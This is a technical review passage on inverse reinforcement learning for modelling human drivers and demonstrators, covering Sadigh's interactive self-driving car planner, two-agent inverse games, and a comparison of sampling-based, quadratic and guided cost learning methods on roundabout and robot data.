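| Simulated task | Straub and colleagues | Maximum causal entropy |
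|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The new method's numbers are better partly because the simulated people behaved as it assumes. Another simulation by Straub and colleagues shows why this assumption can matter. An agent first moved towards a light, where it could judge its own position better, and then went to its target. The comparison method inferred that the agent liked being near the light, while Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. Their method still assumes a fixed sequence length and a known form for the dynamics and noise, and they expect it to fail when a person's beliefs have several peaks or when there are many parameters to infer.

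Wang and colleagues remove the fixed length as well as the deterministic dynamics. They consider a demonstrator who minimises a cost over an unlimited future, with later costs counting for less. If V is the lowest total cost from each state and α the discount per step, then for every state and action

cost(s, a) + α × average V(s′) − V(s) ≥ 0

with equality for the actions the demonstrator takes. Their algorithm looks for cost weights and a function V that satisfy the inequality everywhere and come as close as possible to equality on the data. V is a polynomial, which makes the problem convex and avoids repeated planning. With more data and higher-degree polynomials, the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost. The weights themselves approach the true ones only when a single answer exists.

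The 2025 version excludes deterministic dynamics because it requires a small change in action to cause only a small change in the probabilities of the next state. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, relax that condition and allow for measurement noise with a known distribution. They also criticise maximum-entropy methods for relying on a strong assumption about behaviour and for solving the planning problem repeatedly. Levine and Koltun's algorithm never plans during fitting, so the criticism about repeated planning does not apply to it. The criticism about behaviour is more serious, but Wang and colleagues also make a strong assumption, that the demonstrator acts optimally and only the measurements are noisy.

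Their method also needs known features and requires a lot of computation in high dimensions. The 2025 experiments covered a linear-quadratic system, temperature control and an inverted pendulum. A general degree-six polynomial in the states and torques of an eight-link arm would have about 594,000 coefficients. The 2012 algorithm therefore still has an advantage for long recordings of bodies with many joints, if the dynamics are nearly deterministic and the features are smooth.

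## Human drivers as modelled by a self-driving car

A self-driving car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles predicts their paths and stays out of the way, so it will merge behind a driver who would have slowed down to let it in. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a car whose planner predicts how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car could make, using reward weights inferred for the driver with Levine and Koltun's method. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the model in detail. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines it with later work on estimating a driver's style during the drive.

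### The driver's reward

Let u_R be the self-driving car's sequence of controls (R for robot), u_H the human driver's, and x₀ the state at the start. Each sequence contains a steering input and an acceleration for every time step. The model is the maximum-entropy distribution over the human's controls, given the car's:

P(u_H | x₀, u_R, w) = exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

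R_H is the driver's total reward and w is the vector of reward weights, which earlier sections called θ. The car's controls affect the reward because the driver cares how close the car comes. But the integral is only over the driver's alternative controls, so the model treats the car's controls as fixed.

Sadigh used five features:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Road edges | c₁ exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge of the road |
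| Lane centre | The same kind of curve, for the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², the squared gap to the speed limit |
| Heading | How well the vehicle points along the road |
| Collision avoidance | A bell-shaped surface around the other car, longest in the direction that car is heading |

The demonstrations came from one person in a driving simulator with a top-down view, where several autonomous cars followed precomputed routes. (*Diversity in Action* describes the 2018 version as using real-world data, but the thesis describes the simulator.)

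To fit the weights, one expands R_H to second order in the human's controls and holds the car's controls at their recorded values. The gradient and Hessian are therefore

g = ∂R_H/∂u_H and H = ∂²R_H/∂u_H²

and the quantity to maximise over w is the closed form from the single-driver case, ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| plus a constant, summed over the demonstrations. Other cars enter the calculation only through the features' derivatives at the recorded controls.

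The collision weight is hard to learn from careful driving because the penalty is a bell curve, which is almost flat far from its centre. Within one standard deviation of the centre, the penalty makes the reward curve upwards. The quadratic approximation only works if the reward curves downwards, so the other features have to outweigh this effect. Recordings are useful when the cars come fairly close but not too close.

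### Weights from motorway lane changes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues published numerical weights for a similar model in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They took 153 left lane changes from video recordings of Interstate 80 in California, fitted the weights on 100 of them and tested on the other 53. To test whether drivers care about the inconvenience they cause, they fitted the model with and without a courtesy feature. This feature measures how much worse off the other driver is than in an alternative situation, such as a road without the merging car, and is zero if the other driver is no worse off.

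The weights in the table multiply costs, so a higher number means a stronger dislike.

| Feature | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap to the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so the weights within one column can't be used to rank the drivers' concerns. Between columns, the weight on speed is about 106 times smaller and the weight on jerk about 116 times larger when courtesy is included, even though the recordings are the same. A weight from such a fit depends heavily on which other features the researcher includes, so the 20,800 is not a reliable measure of how much drivers value speed.

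On the 53 test cases, the courtesy model's trajectories were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is reasonable evidence that the extra feature captures something about lane changes, even if the individual weights are poorly determined.

Sun and colleagues also assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, so they set the gradient there to zero in the approximation. Taken literally, this leaves only ½ ln|−H|, which has no maximum, so a working fit has to keep the gradient term.

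### Planning through the driver's response

Once the weights are fitted, the car treats them as fixed. For any plan u_R, it predicts that the driver will choose the best response:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

The car then looks for the plan that maximises its own reward, R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)). Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, describes it as a leader–follower game.

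To improve a plan step by step, the car needs the slope of its reward with respect to its own controls. By the chain rule, this slope has a direct part and a part that passes through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The difficult term is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the change in the driver's response per unit change in the car's plan. There is no formula for u_H*, but at the best response the driver's reward has zero slope. That must remain true when the car's plan changes slightly, so one can differentiate the condition itself:

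(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

Solving for the unknown term gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

This technique, called *implicit differentiation*, inverts the Hessian from the fitting formula, but evaluates it at the predicted response instead of at a recording.

Return to the driver at 20 metres per second where the limit is 25, with weights of −2 on the speed gap and −3 on discomfort. A self-driving car is just ahead at the same speed. The driver accelerates at a, the car at b, and the driver also dislikes any difference between the two speeds:

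R_H = −2(5 − a)² − 3a² − 5(a − b)²

The slope with respect to a is 20 − 20a + 10b. Setting it to zero gives the best response, a = 1 + b/2, which rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in b. The formula gives the same sensitivity, −10/(−20) = 0.5, because the Hessian is −20 and the mixed derivative is 10.

Now suppose the car's reward is −4a − b², which favours a slower driver but penalises the car's own braking. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle uses only the direct slope, −2b, which is zero at b = 0, so it keeps its speed constant and the driver accelerates at 1. A car that includes the driver's response uses the total slope, −2b − 4 × 0.5, which is zero at b = −1, so it brakes gently and the driver accelerates at 0.5.

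The car optimises its plan with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive slopes. It plans a short time ahead, carries out the first step, observes what the driver does and plans again. Sadigh reports that this runs in close to real time. Replanning limits the effect of a wrong prediction, because the next plan starts from where the driver actually is.

The derivative describes only small changes. If the driver's best response jumps from braking to changing lanes when the car moves over by another ten centimetres, the formula does not predict it.

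### A noisy driver in fitting and a perfect one in planning

The fitting and planning stages use different models of the driver. A poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues presents both. For learning, the human is "noisily optimal" and chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(R_H), while for planning the human maximises R_H.

In the example, the driver's acceleration under the fitted model is normally distributed with mean 1 + b/2 and variance 1/20. The planner uses only the mean, so it does not use the overall size of the weights, which was estimated by maximum likelihood from the scatter in the demonstrations.

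This matters when a rare response is dangerous. Suppose the car's manoeuvre is safe only if the driver accelerates at less than 1. With b = −1, the expected acceleration is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the driver exceeds the limit about 1.3% of the time. A more erratic driver, whose weights are a quarter as large, exceeds it 13% of the time, but the planner makes the same choice for both drivers.

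The simplification is harmless if the car's reward is linear in the driver's action, as in the example, because averaging over the whole distribution leads to the same plan. It can be misleading near a collision, where a response slightly worse than expected does much more harm than a slightly better one does good. Sadigh names planning with the full distribution as an important next step.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

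Sadigh tested the car on ten people, two women and eight men, who had all held a licence for at least two years. They drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward favoured speed and penalised collisions, much like the learned human reward. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for some effect on the human, and nobody programmed the resulting manoeuvres by hand.

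| Desired effect | What the car did | Result against control |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Lower squared speed, F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Driver moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001); overall F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Driver crosses a junction before the car | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

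These statistics are large compared with the variation between drives, so the car clearly influenced the people in this study. The numbers in brackets reflect repeated drives by the same ten people, so the evidence is weaker for drivers in general. The participants were also in no danger, and a driver on a real road might respond differently to a car that merges abruptly or reverses at a junction.

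The study supports the direction of the predicted responses, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights are accurate. Almost anyone will slow down when a car moves in front, so a model with badly wrong weights could produce the same result. In the worked example, the car's braking would still lower the driver's acceleration if the true sensitivity were 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.5. Sadigh plots the path of a simulated driver who follows the model perfectly, and the real drivers moved towards that path without matching it.

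The study did not test the weights, either by comparing predicted and actual responses on new drives or by running the same planner with a different model of the driver. It learned the weights from one person and applied them to ten others, so individual differences could account for some of the mismatch.

### Finding out what kind of driver is there

Some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't notice it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore let the car keep a probability for each of several driver types and update it after every response:

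new probability of a type ∝ old probability × P(u_H | x, u_R, type)

The car can also choose actions that make the driver types easier to tell apart. It adds the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs to its usual reward, with a factor that balances learning against the task and collision avoidance.

Suppose an attentive driver has the reward in the example, and a distracted driver has the same reward without the last term because they ignore the car ahead. If the car accelerates at 2, both types are expected to accelerate at 2, and only the difference in their scatter around that value could distinguish them. If the car brakes at 2, the attentive driver should hold a steady speed, while the distracted one should still accelerate at 2. If the car assigned both types equal probability beforehand, an observed acceleration of 0.5 then makes the attentive type about 9,000 times as probable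 as the distracted one.

This update depends on the partition function, which differs between types. Comparing exp(R_H) without dividing by Z would always favour the distracted type, because removing a penalty can only raise the reward. The update also depends on the size of the weights, which determines how surprising each response is. The planner for a single known driver could ignore both the partition function and the size of the weights.

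In simulations, the car probed the driver by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction. It estimated whether the driver was attentive more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. Sadigh and colleagues also tested the method on people who either paid attention or used a phone, and report that probing did significantly better than watching. This is a stricter test of the driver model than making someone slow down, because the model for the driver's actual type has to predict their behaviour better than the model for the other type.

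The distracted driver's weights were those fitted to the simulator demonstrations, with the collision-avoidance weights lowered by hand. They were not learned from distracted people. The model therefore needed only to predict that distracted drivers react less.

A car that is good at influencing people can be unpleasant to share a road with. Sun and colleagues observe that such cars cut people off and inch forward at junctions to go first. In simulation, they added the courtesy term to the car's own objective. As the term's weight increased, the car left a larger gap, and it merged behind a driver if that driver was going fast enough. They caution that a reward learned from human drivers may be useful for predicting them but not be the right objective for a self-driving car.

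### Drivers who anticipate the car

The best-response model assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and never tries to change it. Real drivers have to guess what the car will do, and they may close a gap early to try to stop it from merging. A driver in the model closes the gap only if that is the best response to a merge that will happen anyway.

Sadigh began with a more general game in which both sides plan ahead and neither knows the other's reward. She simplified it because solving it takes too much computation and because people do not appear to work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks. She argued that, over a short horizon, a driver can extrapolate the car's motion well enough to treat its plan as known. She acknowledged that the simplification would fail in adversarial situations.

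*Diversity in Action* objects that this arrangement makes the two sides take turns and announce their actions in advance. It also objects to fitting one person's reward with everybody else's actions held fixed. Holding them fixed was appropriate for Sadigh's demonstrations, in which the other cars followed fixed routes, but it is doubtful for recordings of two people reacting to each other.

Replacing the self-driving car in the example with a second human, who has the same reward and starting speed as the first, shows what can go wrong. Each driver must choose an acceleration for the next second without seeing the other's choice. Each expects the other to accelerate at 2, and the best response to 2 is 1 + 2/2 = 2, so their choices are scattered independently around 2.

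An observer who assumes that the first driver knows the second driver's acceleration will expect the two drivers' accelerations to rise and fall together. The recordings show no such link. The fit therefore sets the weight on the speed difference to 0 instead of 5 and raises the other two weights from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6. The observer wrongly concludes that the first driver doesn't care about the other car, when the driver just couldn't see what it was about to do.

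A model that allows for simultaneous choices does not make this inference. It still needs recordings from several starting speeds to find the weight of 5, because weights of 4, 6 and 0 explain a single starting point equally well. More varied recordings reduce the single-driver method's error but do not remove it.

### Extending the approximation to two people

*Diversity in Action* calls its method general-sum multi-agent continuous inverse optimal control. "General-sum" means that the two agents can have any pair of rewards, from fully shared to directly opposed. Each agent treats the other as part of an uncertain environment. For agent i facing agent j, the value of an action is

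Q_i(x, u_i) = average over u_j of [r_i + V_i(next state)]

V_i(x) = ln ∫ exp Q_i(x, u_i) du_i

where agent j's action follows j's own policy. This is the maximum-causal-entropy recursion from the bridge example, with the other person's choice in place of the weather or the traffic.

The method extends Levine and Koltun's backward recursion to both agents and expands both rewards around the recorded pair of trajectories. Each agent's policy is Gaussian, and its mean depends on the mean of the other agent's policy. At every step, the two means satisfy a pair of linear equations, which the method solves together, as in the example above where both drivers arrived at 2.

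Each policy also describes how an agent will react when the other strays from the recorded path. The values at earlier steps include these reactions, so an agent can account for how its current action will affect the other's later ones. In the best-response model, the human driver does not anticipate the car's reactions in this way.

One infers the weights by gradient ascent on the sum of the log densities of both people's recorded actions, differentiating through the whole recursion. The two people can have different weights.

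### Recovering weights in simulation

The first tests used two simulated walkers with a common goal. The reward penalised their distance from the goal, their effort and the square of the sum of their actions. The method generated 2,000 pairs of trajectories, each 14 steps long, and recovered the true weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from them. It also recovered the weights when they differed between the walkers.

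The table shows the single-agent method's results on the same kind of data, with the other walker's path held fixed. The ranges cover three repetitions.

| Weight | True value, walker 1 | Single-agent fit | True value, walker 2 | Single-agent fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 0.40 | 0.245–0.248 | 0.20 | 0.122–0.123 |
| Effort | 1.50 | 1.017–1.043 | 1.00 | 0.712–0.723 |
| Interaction | 2.50 | 1.945–1.954 | 3.00 | 2.042–2.060 |

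Every estimate is too low, by between 22% and 39%. This is probably because the single-agent method assumes each walker knew the other's whole future path, so any failure to prepare for it looks like noise. The reductions differ between weights, so they would change the responses predicted even by a planner that uses only best responses, which a uniform reduction would not affect. The interaction weight fell to zero in the one-second example but not here, because these walkers could respond at each step to what the other had just done.

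Some earlier methods, including that of Kretzschmar and colleagues, make the opposite assumption and treat several people as if a single brain controlled them, which also causes errors. In the walking task, this gives the same average paths but 1.9 times the variance, because perfectly coordinated walkers can cancel out each other's deviations. Fitted to walkers who coordinated this way, the two-agent method returned weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, roughly half the true values. An observer therefore has to know how well people can coordinate before interpreting the size of their weights.

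The simulated walkers behaved exactly as one or the other model assumes, so these tests check internal consistency. They show how large the bias can be if people choose simultaneously, but not whether people do.

### A pedestrian and a car

The last experiment simulated a pedestrian and a car at a zebra crossing for 12 time steps. Both started from rest and had rewards for lane keeping, speed and progress. The car had an additional reward for its interaction with the pedestrian. The researchers set these rewards by hand, so the experiment tested prediction, not inference.

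In one version, the pedestrian cared only about their own reward, and the car waited until they had crossed. In the other, the pedestrian also valued the car's progress and hurried at the start to make room for the car. A fully shared reward could not represent this partial consideration because it would make the pedestrian adopt all of the car's aims.

Because the rewards were not quadratic, the method had to re-expand them around each new pair of trajectories. This took half a second for one starting guess and 0.6 seconds for a hundred on a graphics processor, so a vehicle could try many guesses. The process is not guaranteed to converge, and it can settle on a local solution.

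A slower calculation on a grid provided a check on the approximation. The average paths were close, though the approximation slightly overshot or undershot the grid solution for some starting guesses. The approximation also matched the spread well for the self-interested pedestrian, whose reward was quadratic, but underestimated it for the car. This error is unsafe because it would make the car appear more predictable than it is.

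*Diversity in Action* leaves tests on real traffic to future work. Its answer to the objection also requires each person to have an accurate idea of how the other chooses, which comes close to the equilibrium reasoning that Sadigh considered unrealistic. The two-agent model may overstate how well people understand each other, just as the best-response model overstates how much the driver knows about the car's next move.

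### Inverse games

The problem of inferring the rewards of several people who respond to one another is called an *inverse game*. Recent work has focused on situations with more than one plausible outcome, such as two cars reaching a narrow gap at the same time. Either car could go first, but a quadratic expansion around one outcome leaves out the other.

*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) represents each agent's behaviour by a set of sampled trajectories, which can include both going first and giving way. A neural network computes the cost that agents impose on each other. The method solves the game for the current network, measures how probable the recorded movements are under the solution, and adjusts the network by differentiating through the solver. It still fits by maximum likelihood and does not approximate behaviour with a single bell curve, but,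 like *Guided Cost Learning*, it gives up interpretable weights.

The problem can be much smaller when the choice really is between two actions. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) studies games in which each of two players has two options, such as going and waiting. One of its estimators assumes that each player responds to the other by choosing an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff. If going while the other car waits is worth one unit more than waiting, a driver who sees the other car wait goes with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The partition function has only two terms, so it needs no approximation.

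Their other estimator assumes a *correlated equilibrium*, in which both players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither would gain by ignoring it. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested both estimators on artificial games of chicken and on simulated traffic, and found trade-offs between ease of interpretation, computation and the range of behaviour each could describe. Reducing a merge to two options makes it easy to analyse who goes first, but leaves out how hard anyone brakes, which the quadratic approximation handles well.

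## Roundabout traffic and the comparison with sampling

Generating many possible trajectories and adding up the exponentials of their rewards can include both outcomes of an encounter, such as entering a roundabout ahead of another car or waiting for it. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared its own version of this method with the quadratic approximation on recorded traffic at roundabouts in the United States. It also tested a method that estimates Z from a single optimised trajectory, and guided cost learning, in which a neural network represents the reward.

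### Three estimates of Z

For each weight update, the quadratic method computes the gradient and Hessian at every demonstration and solves a set of linear equations for each one. It ignores other peaks and any difference between the real peak and a parabola.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard published the single-trajectory method in 2015. At every update, a planner finds the best trajectory τ* under the current weights, and exp(R(τ*)) replaces the whole integral. The log-likelihood of a demonstration τ becomes

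ln P(τ) ≈ R(τ) − R(τ*)

The gradient of the method's objective is the demonstration's features minus those of the best trajectory. With 80 demonstrations from different starting points, each update requires solving 80 planning problems. The method can account for distant alternatives if the planner finds them, but it ignores how widely people's trajectories vary around the best one.

This omission brings back the problem of zero weights. No demonstration can have a higher reward than the best trajectory, so the approximate log-likelihood is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when all the weights are zero. For the driver who accelerated at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the exact weights of 6.25 and 2.08 give an average approximate log-likelihood of −0.5, and halving them raises it to −0.25. To produce usable weights, the optimization has to stop early or hold one weight fixed. At best,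 it recovers the ratios of the weights, but not how reliably the driver chooses high-reward trajectories.

The sampling method replaces the integral with a sum over K generated trajectories:

Z ≈ exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) + … + exp(R(τ_K))

The slope is the observed features minus a weighted average of the samples' features, where each sample's weight is its share of the sum. Wu and colleagues generate the samples once, before fitting, so each update only recomputes the rewards and the shares. The method leaves out any trajectory that the sampler doesn't produce.

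The answer also depends on how many samples of each kind the sampler produces. In the swerving example, 80% of drivers passed the obstacle on the right, and the exact fit gave a preference for the right of about 0.7. If a sampler produces three trajectories on the right for every one on the left, all one metre from the middle, the plain sum gives a preference of only 0.14, because the larger number of trajectories on the right already accounts for most of the imbalance. A sampler that matched the drivers exactly, with four on the right for every one on the left, would give a preference of zero. A more realistic sampler can therefore make the fitted weights less informative.

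*Importance sampling* corrects this by dividing each term by q(τ), the probability density with which the sampler produces that trajectory. In the example, this restores the answer of 0.7. Wu and colleagues instead divide the range of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. This does not quite reproduce the original integral, which gives every trajectory equal weight, however many share the same features.

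### The roundabout experiment

Wu and colleagues' sampler first searches for collision-free paths, using artificial forces that pull a path towards the lane centre and push it away from obstacles. A simulated steering controller then smooths each path so that a car could follow it. The sampler next computes the fastest speed profile within the car's physical limits and samples cubic speed curves around it. When two cars are heading for the same point, it computes speeds separately for going first and for yielding.

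The free-driving data consisted of 113 trajectories across a roundabout, 80 for training and 33 for testing. The interactive data consisted of 233 pairs in which one car merged while another was already in the roundabout, 150 for training and 83 for testing. All recordings had ten time steps per second.

For free driving, the reward had four features: the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, squared acceleration along the road, squared sideways acceleration and squared jerk, each averaged over the trajectory. The interactive reward had two more, both based on where the cars would be over the next second if they kept their current speeds. *Future distance* penalises a small gap between the cars. *Future interaction distance* penalises cars that are nearly the same distance from the point where their routes cross. Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its largest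 value in the data.

They fixed the rationality coefficient β at 1, so the size of the weights determines how strongly the model favors high-reward trajectories. They also added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to compensate for errors in the choice of features. Guided cost learning took the trajectories directly as input instead of these features.

### Accuracy and training time

The position error is the distance between the real trajectory and the best trajectory under the learned reward. A method wins a test case when it gives the real trajectory a higher likelihood than the other methods do.

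| Measure | Sampling | Single trajectory | Quadratic | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving: position error (m) | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 3.73 ± 1.95 |
| Free driving: log-likelihood | −238.98 | −398.93 | −662.16 | −1377.65 |
| Free driving: wins | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free driving: training time (min) | 6 | 1,800 | 60 | 40 |
| Interactive: position error (m) | 0.066 ± 0.038 | 0.14 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.14 | 1.53 ± 1.16 |
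| Interactive: log-likelihood | −515.97 | −802.01 | −595.27 | −1196.75 |
| Interactive: wins | 63 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Interactive: training time (min) | 5 | 1,260 | 90 | 30 |

The interactive wins add up to 76, which leaves seven of the 83 test pairs unaccounted for.

The next table gives the feature deviation, a measure of relative error in each feature. It excludes guided cost learning, which has no such features.

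| Feature | Sampling | Single trajectory | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving: acceleration | 0.16 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0.48 ± 0.42 |
| Free driving: jerk | 0.20 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.19 | 0.23 ± 0.17 |
| Free driving: speed | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.07 |
| Free driving: sideways acceleration | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| Interactive: acceleration | 0.15 ± 0.24 | 0.69 ± 1.04 | 0.42 ± 0.77 |
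| Interactive: jerk | 0.54 ± 0.19 | 0.55 ± 0.40 | 0.69 ± 0.26 |
| Interactive: speed | 0.034 ± 0.026 | 0.083 ± 0.11 | 0.064 ± 0.10 |
| Interactive: sideways acceleration | 0.19 ± 0.24 | 0.20 ± 0.23 | 0.26 ± 0.23 |
| Interactive: future distance | 0.012 ± 0.0078 | 0.021 ± 0.018 | 0.023 ± 0.012 |
| Interactive: future interaction distance | 0.032 ± 0.045 | 0.043 ± 0.066 | 0.045 ± 0.10 |

These errors are more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute measurements. As written, the paper's formula for position error divides the norm of the whole difference between two trajectories by the number of steps, so an error of 0.066 over 50 steps could mean that the cars were typically almost half a metre apart. The formula for feature deviation also divides by the number of steps, although the features are already averages.

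Wu and colleagues also tested the trained models on merges at locations with different road layouts.

| New locations | Sampling | Single trajectory | Quadratic | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving: position error (m) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 46.70 |
| Free driving: log-likelihood | −399.85 | −472.51 | −1153.74 | −3140.24 |
| Interactive: position error (m) | 0.072 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
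| Interactive: log-likelihood | −571.60 | −870.72 | −621.13 | −2898.64 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method predicts more accurately, generalises better and trains faster than the other three. The evidence is stronger on some measures than others. In free driving, the quadratic method's position error was only two centimetres larger. If the figures after ± are standard deviations and the errors are independent, that gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The gap in interactive driving, 0.066 against 0.14, is more than four standard errors and is unlikely to be chance.

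The sampler may have done better because merging drivers choose between going first and yielding, and the quadratic approximation covers only the choice the recorded driver made. But the sampler had both options built in, along with lane-keeping, collision avoidance and a tendency to drive as fast as the car allows. A quadratic method with a separate bell curve for each option might have come somewhat closer to the sampler's performance. The experiment did not include one, so it cannot separate the benefit of sampling from that of the extra driving knowledge.

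The correction for uneven samples matters too. Without it, the sampling method's position error in free driving rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which is worse than the quadratic method's 0.23, and its log-likelihood fell from −238.98 to −259.06. In the interactive data, the log-likelihood without the correction was −557.31 instead of −515.97, but the position error was slightly better, at 0.067 against 0.072. (The main comparison reports 0.066 for the corrected version.)

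### Why the likelihoods favour the sampler

The likelihood comparison looks decisive, since the sampling method won all 33 free-driving cases. Wu and colleagues calculated the likelihood of each real trajectory τ as

exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τₘ)))

where the sum covers the trajectories from their own sampler, whichever method had learned the reward. The score therefore measures how well the weights suit this particular set of samples.

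If the reported numbers are totals over the 33 test trajectories, the quadratic method averaged about −20 per trajectory, or a probability of roughly one in 500 million. With weights of zero, the real trajectory and all the samples would be equally probable, so zero weights would have beaten the quadratic method unless each trajectory had more than about 500 million samples. That many samples is implausible, because the sampler took about a minute to generate samples for the whole training set.

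The most likely reason is the size of the weights. Under the best-fitting quadratic weights, recorded drives earn on average half a unit of reward per action less than their estimated peaks. An eight-second drive with ten accelerations a second would fall 40 units short. That is normal under the continuous model, because slightly uneven drives vastly outnumber perfectly smooth ones. The sampler's cubic speed curves leave out nearly all the uneven drives, so a recorded drive is compared mainly with smoother trajectories that earn more reward. The quadratic method's weights can then give recorded drives a very low likelihood even if the ratios between the weights are correct.

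The paper's formula for the quadratic expansion also lacks the factor of ½ on the second-order term. If the code had the same error, all the fitted weights would be twice as large. The best trajectory would stay the same, but the likelihood could fall further.

The training times also depend on the implementation. Wu and colleagues attribute the quadratic method's 60 to 90 minutes mainly to computing gradients and Hessians. Computing each feature's derivatives once before fitting, or using the 2012 algorithm, might narrow the gap with sampling. The single-trajectory method's 21 to 30 hours are harder to reduce because the method has to plan again at every update.

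Wu and colleagues also report that the quadratic method's training was sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, and that the Hessian could cause numerical problems. The objections above do not remove these weaknesses. One would expect such problems when a recorded drive lies where the reward curves upward in some direction.

The sampler also affects what the learned weights mean. With the weight on acceleration set to 1, the others were as follows:

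| Feature | Free driving | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Future distance | – | 0.007 |
| Future interaction distance | – | 0.022 |

Wu and colleagues infer that drivers care most about acceleration along the road. The sampler had already removed paths that led to collisions, so the weights describe preferences among the safe, lane-following trajectories that remain. The low weight of 0.007 on future distance is therefore not evidence that drivers hardly mind a crash. A planner that used this reward without the same safety checks could drive dangerously close to other cars.

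### Guided cost learning and adaptive samples

A sampler with less built-in knowledge can waste almost all its samples. Suppose a driver's accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.245, as in the three-acceleration example, and a sampler draws accelerations evenly between −8 and 4. About 8% of its draws will lie within two standard deviations of the driver's average. If it draws sequences of ten independent accelerations, only about one sequence in 76 billion will stay within that range at every step.

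The ideal sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(R), but R is not yet known. Finn and colleagues therefore developed guided cost learning, which improves the sampler and the reward together, whereas earlier methods had sampled uniformly or near the demonstrations and kept the same sampler throughout. The robot runs its current controller a few times and uses these trajectories, with importance weights, to estimate Z and update the reward. It then improves the controller under the new reward and repeats the process. Because the controller maximises reward plus entropy, its trajectories should gradually approach the maximum-entropy distribution.

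Each controller update fits a linear model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories and runs an LQR backward pass. A limit on how much the controller can change keeps it close to the region where the linear model is valid. The sampler is therefore itself a local Gaussian approximation. Importance weights correct its densities wherever it produces samples, but if the controller only passes an obstacle on the right, they cannot supply the missing trajectories on the left.

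Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the set of samples. If no sample resembles a demonstration, a flexible neural network can raise the demonstration's reward indefinitely without raising the estimate of Z. They found that this often happened with small batches.

The method was tested on a simulated point mass whose true distribution was known. The divergence from that distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 when the importance weights used the demonstrations' true densities and 273 when they used estimated densities. Without importance weights, the method recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated the spread. This is good evidence that uneven sampling can distort the size of the reward weights as well as their ratios.

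Experiments on a real robot arm compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, which keeps its sampler fixed. In the first task, placing a plate in a dish rack, guided cost learning succeeded in every trial and relative entropy IRL in none. In the second, the robot poured almonds into a cup at positions absent from the demonstrations. Guided cost learning got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL. Neither method learned to pour with a simpler reward that was quadratic in the robot's measured state.

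The 84.7% came from the controller the robot learned alongside the reward. When Finn and colleagues kept only the reward and trained a new controller with it, the figure dropped to 34%. They acknowledge that for complex movements, the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. Replacing the quadratic approximation with samples did not remove that limitation.

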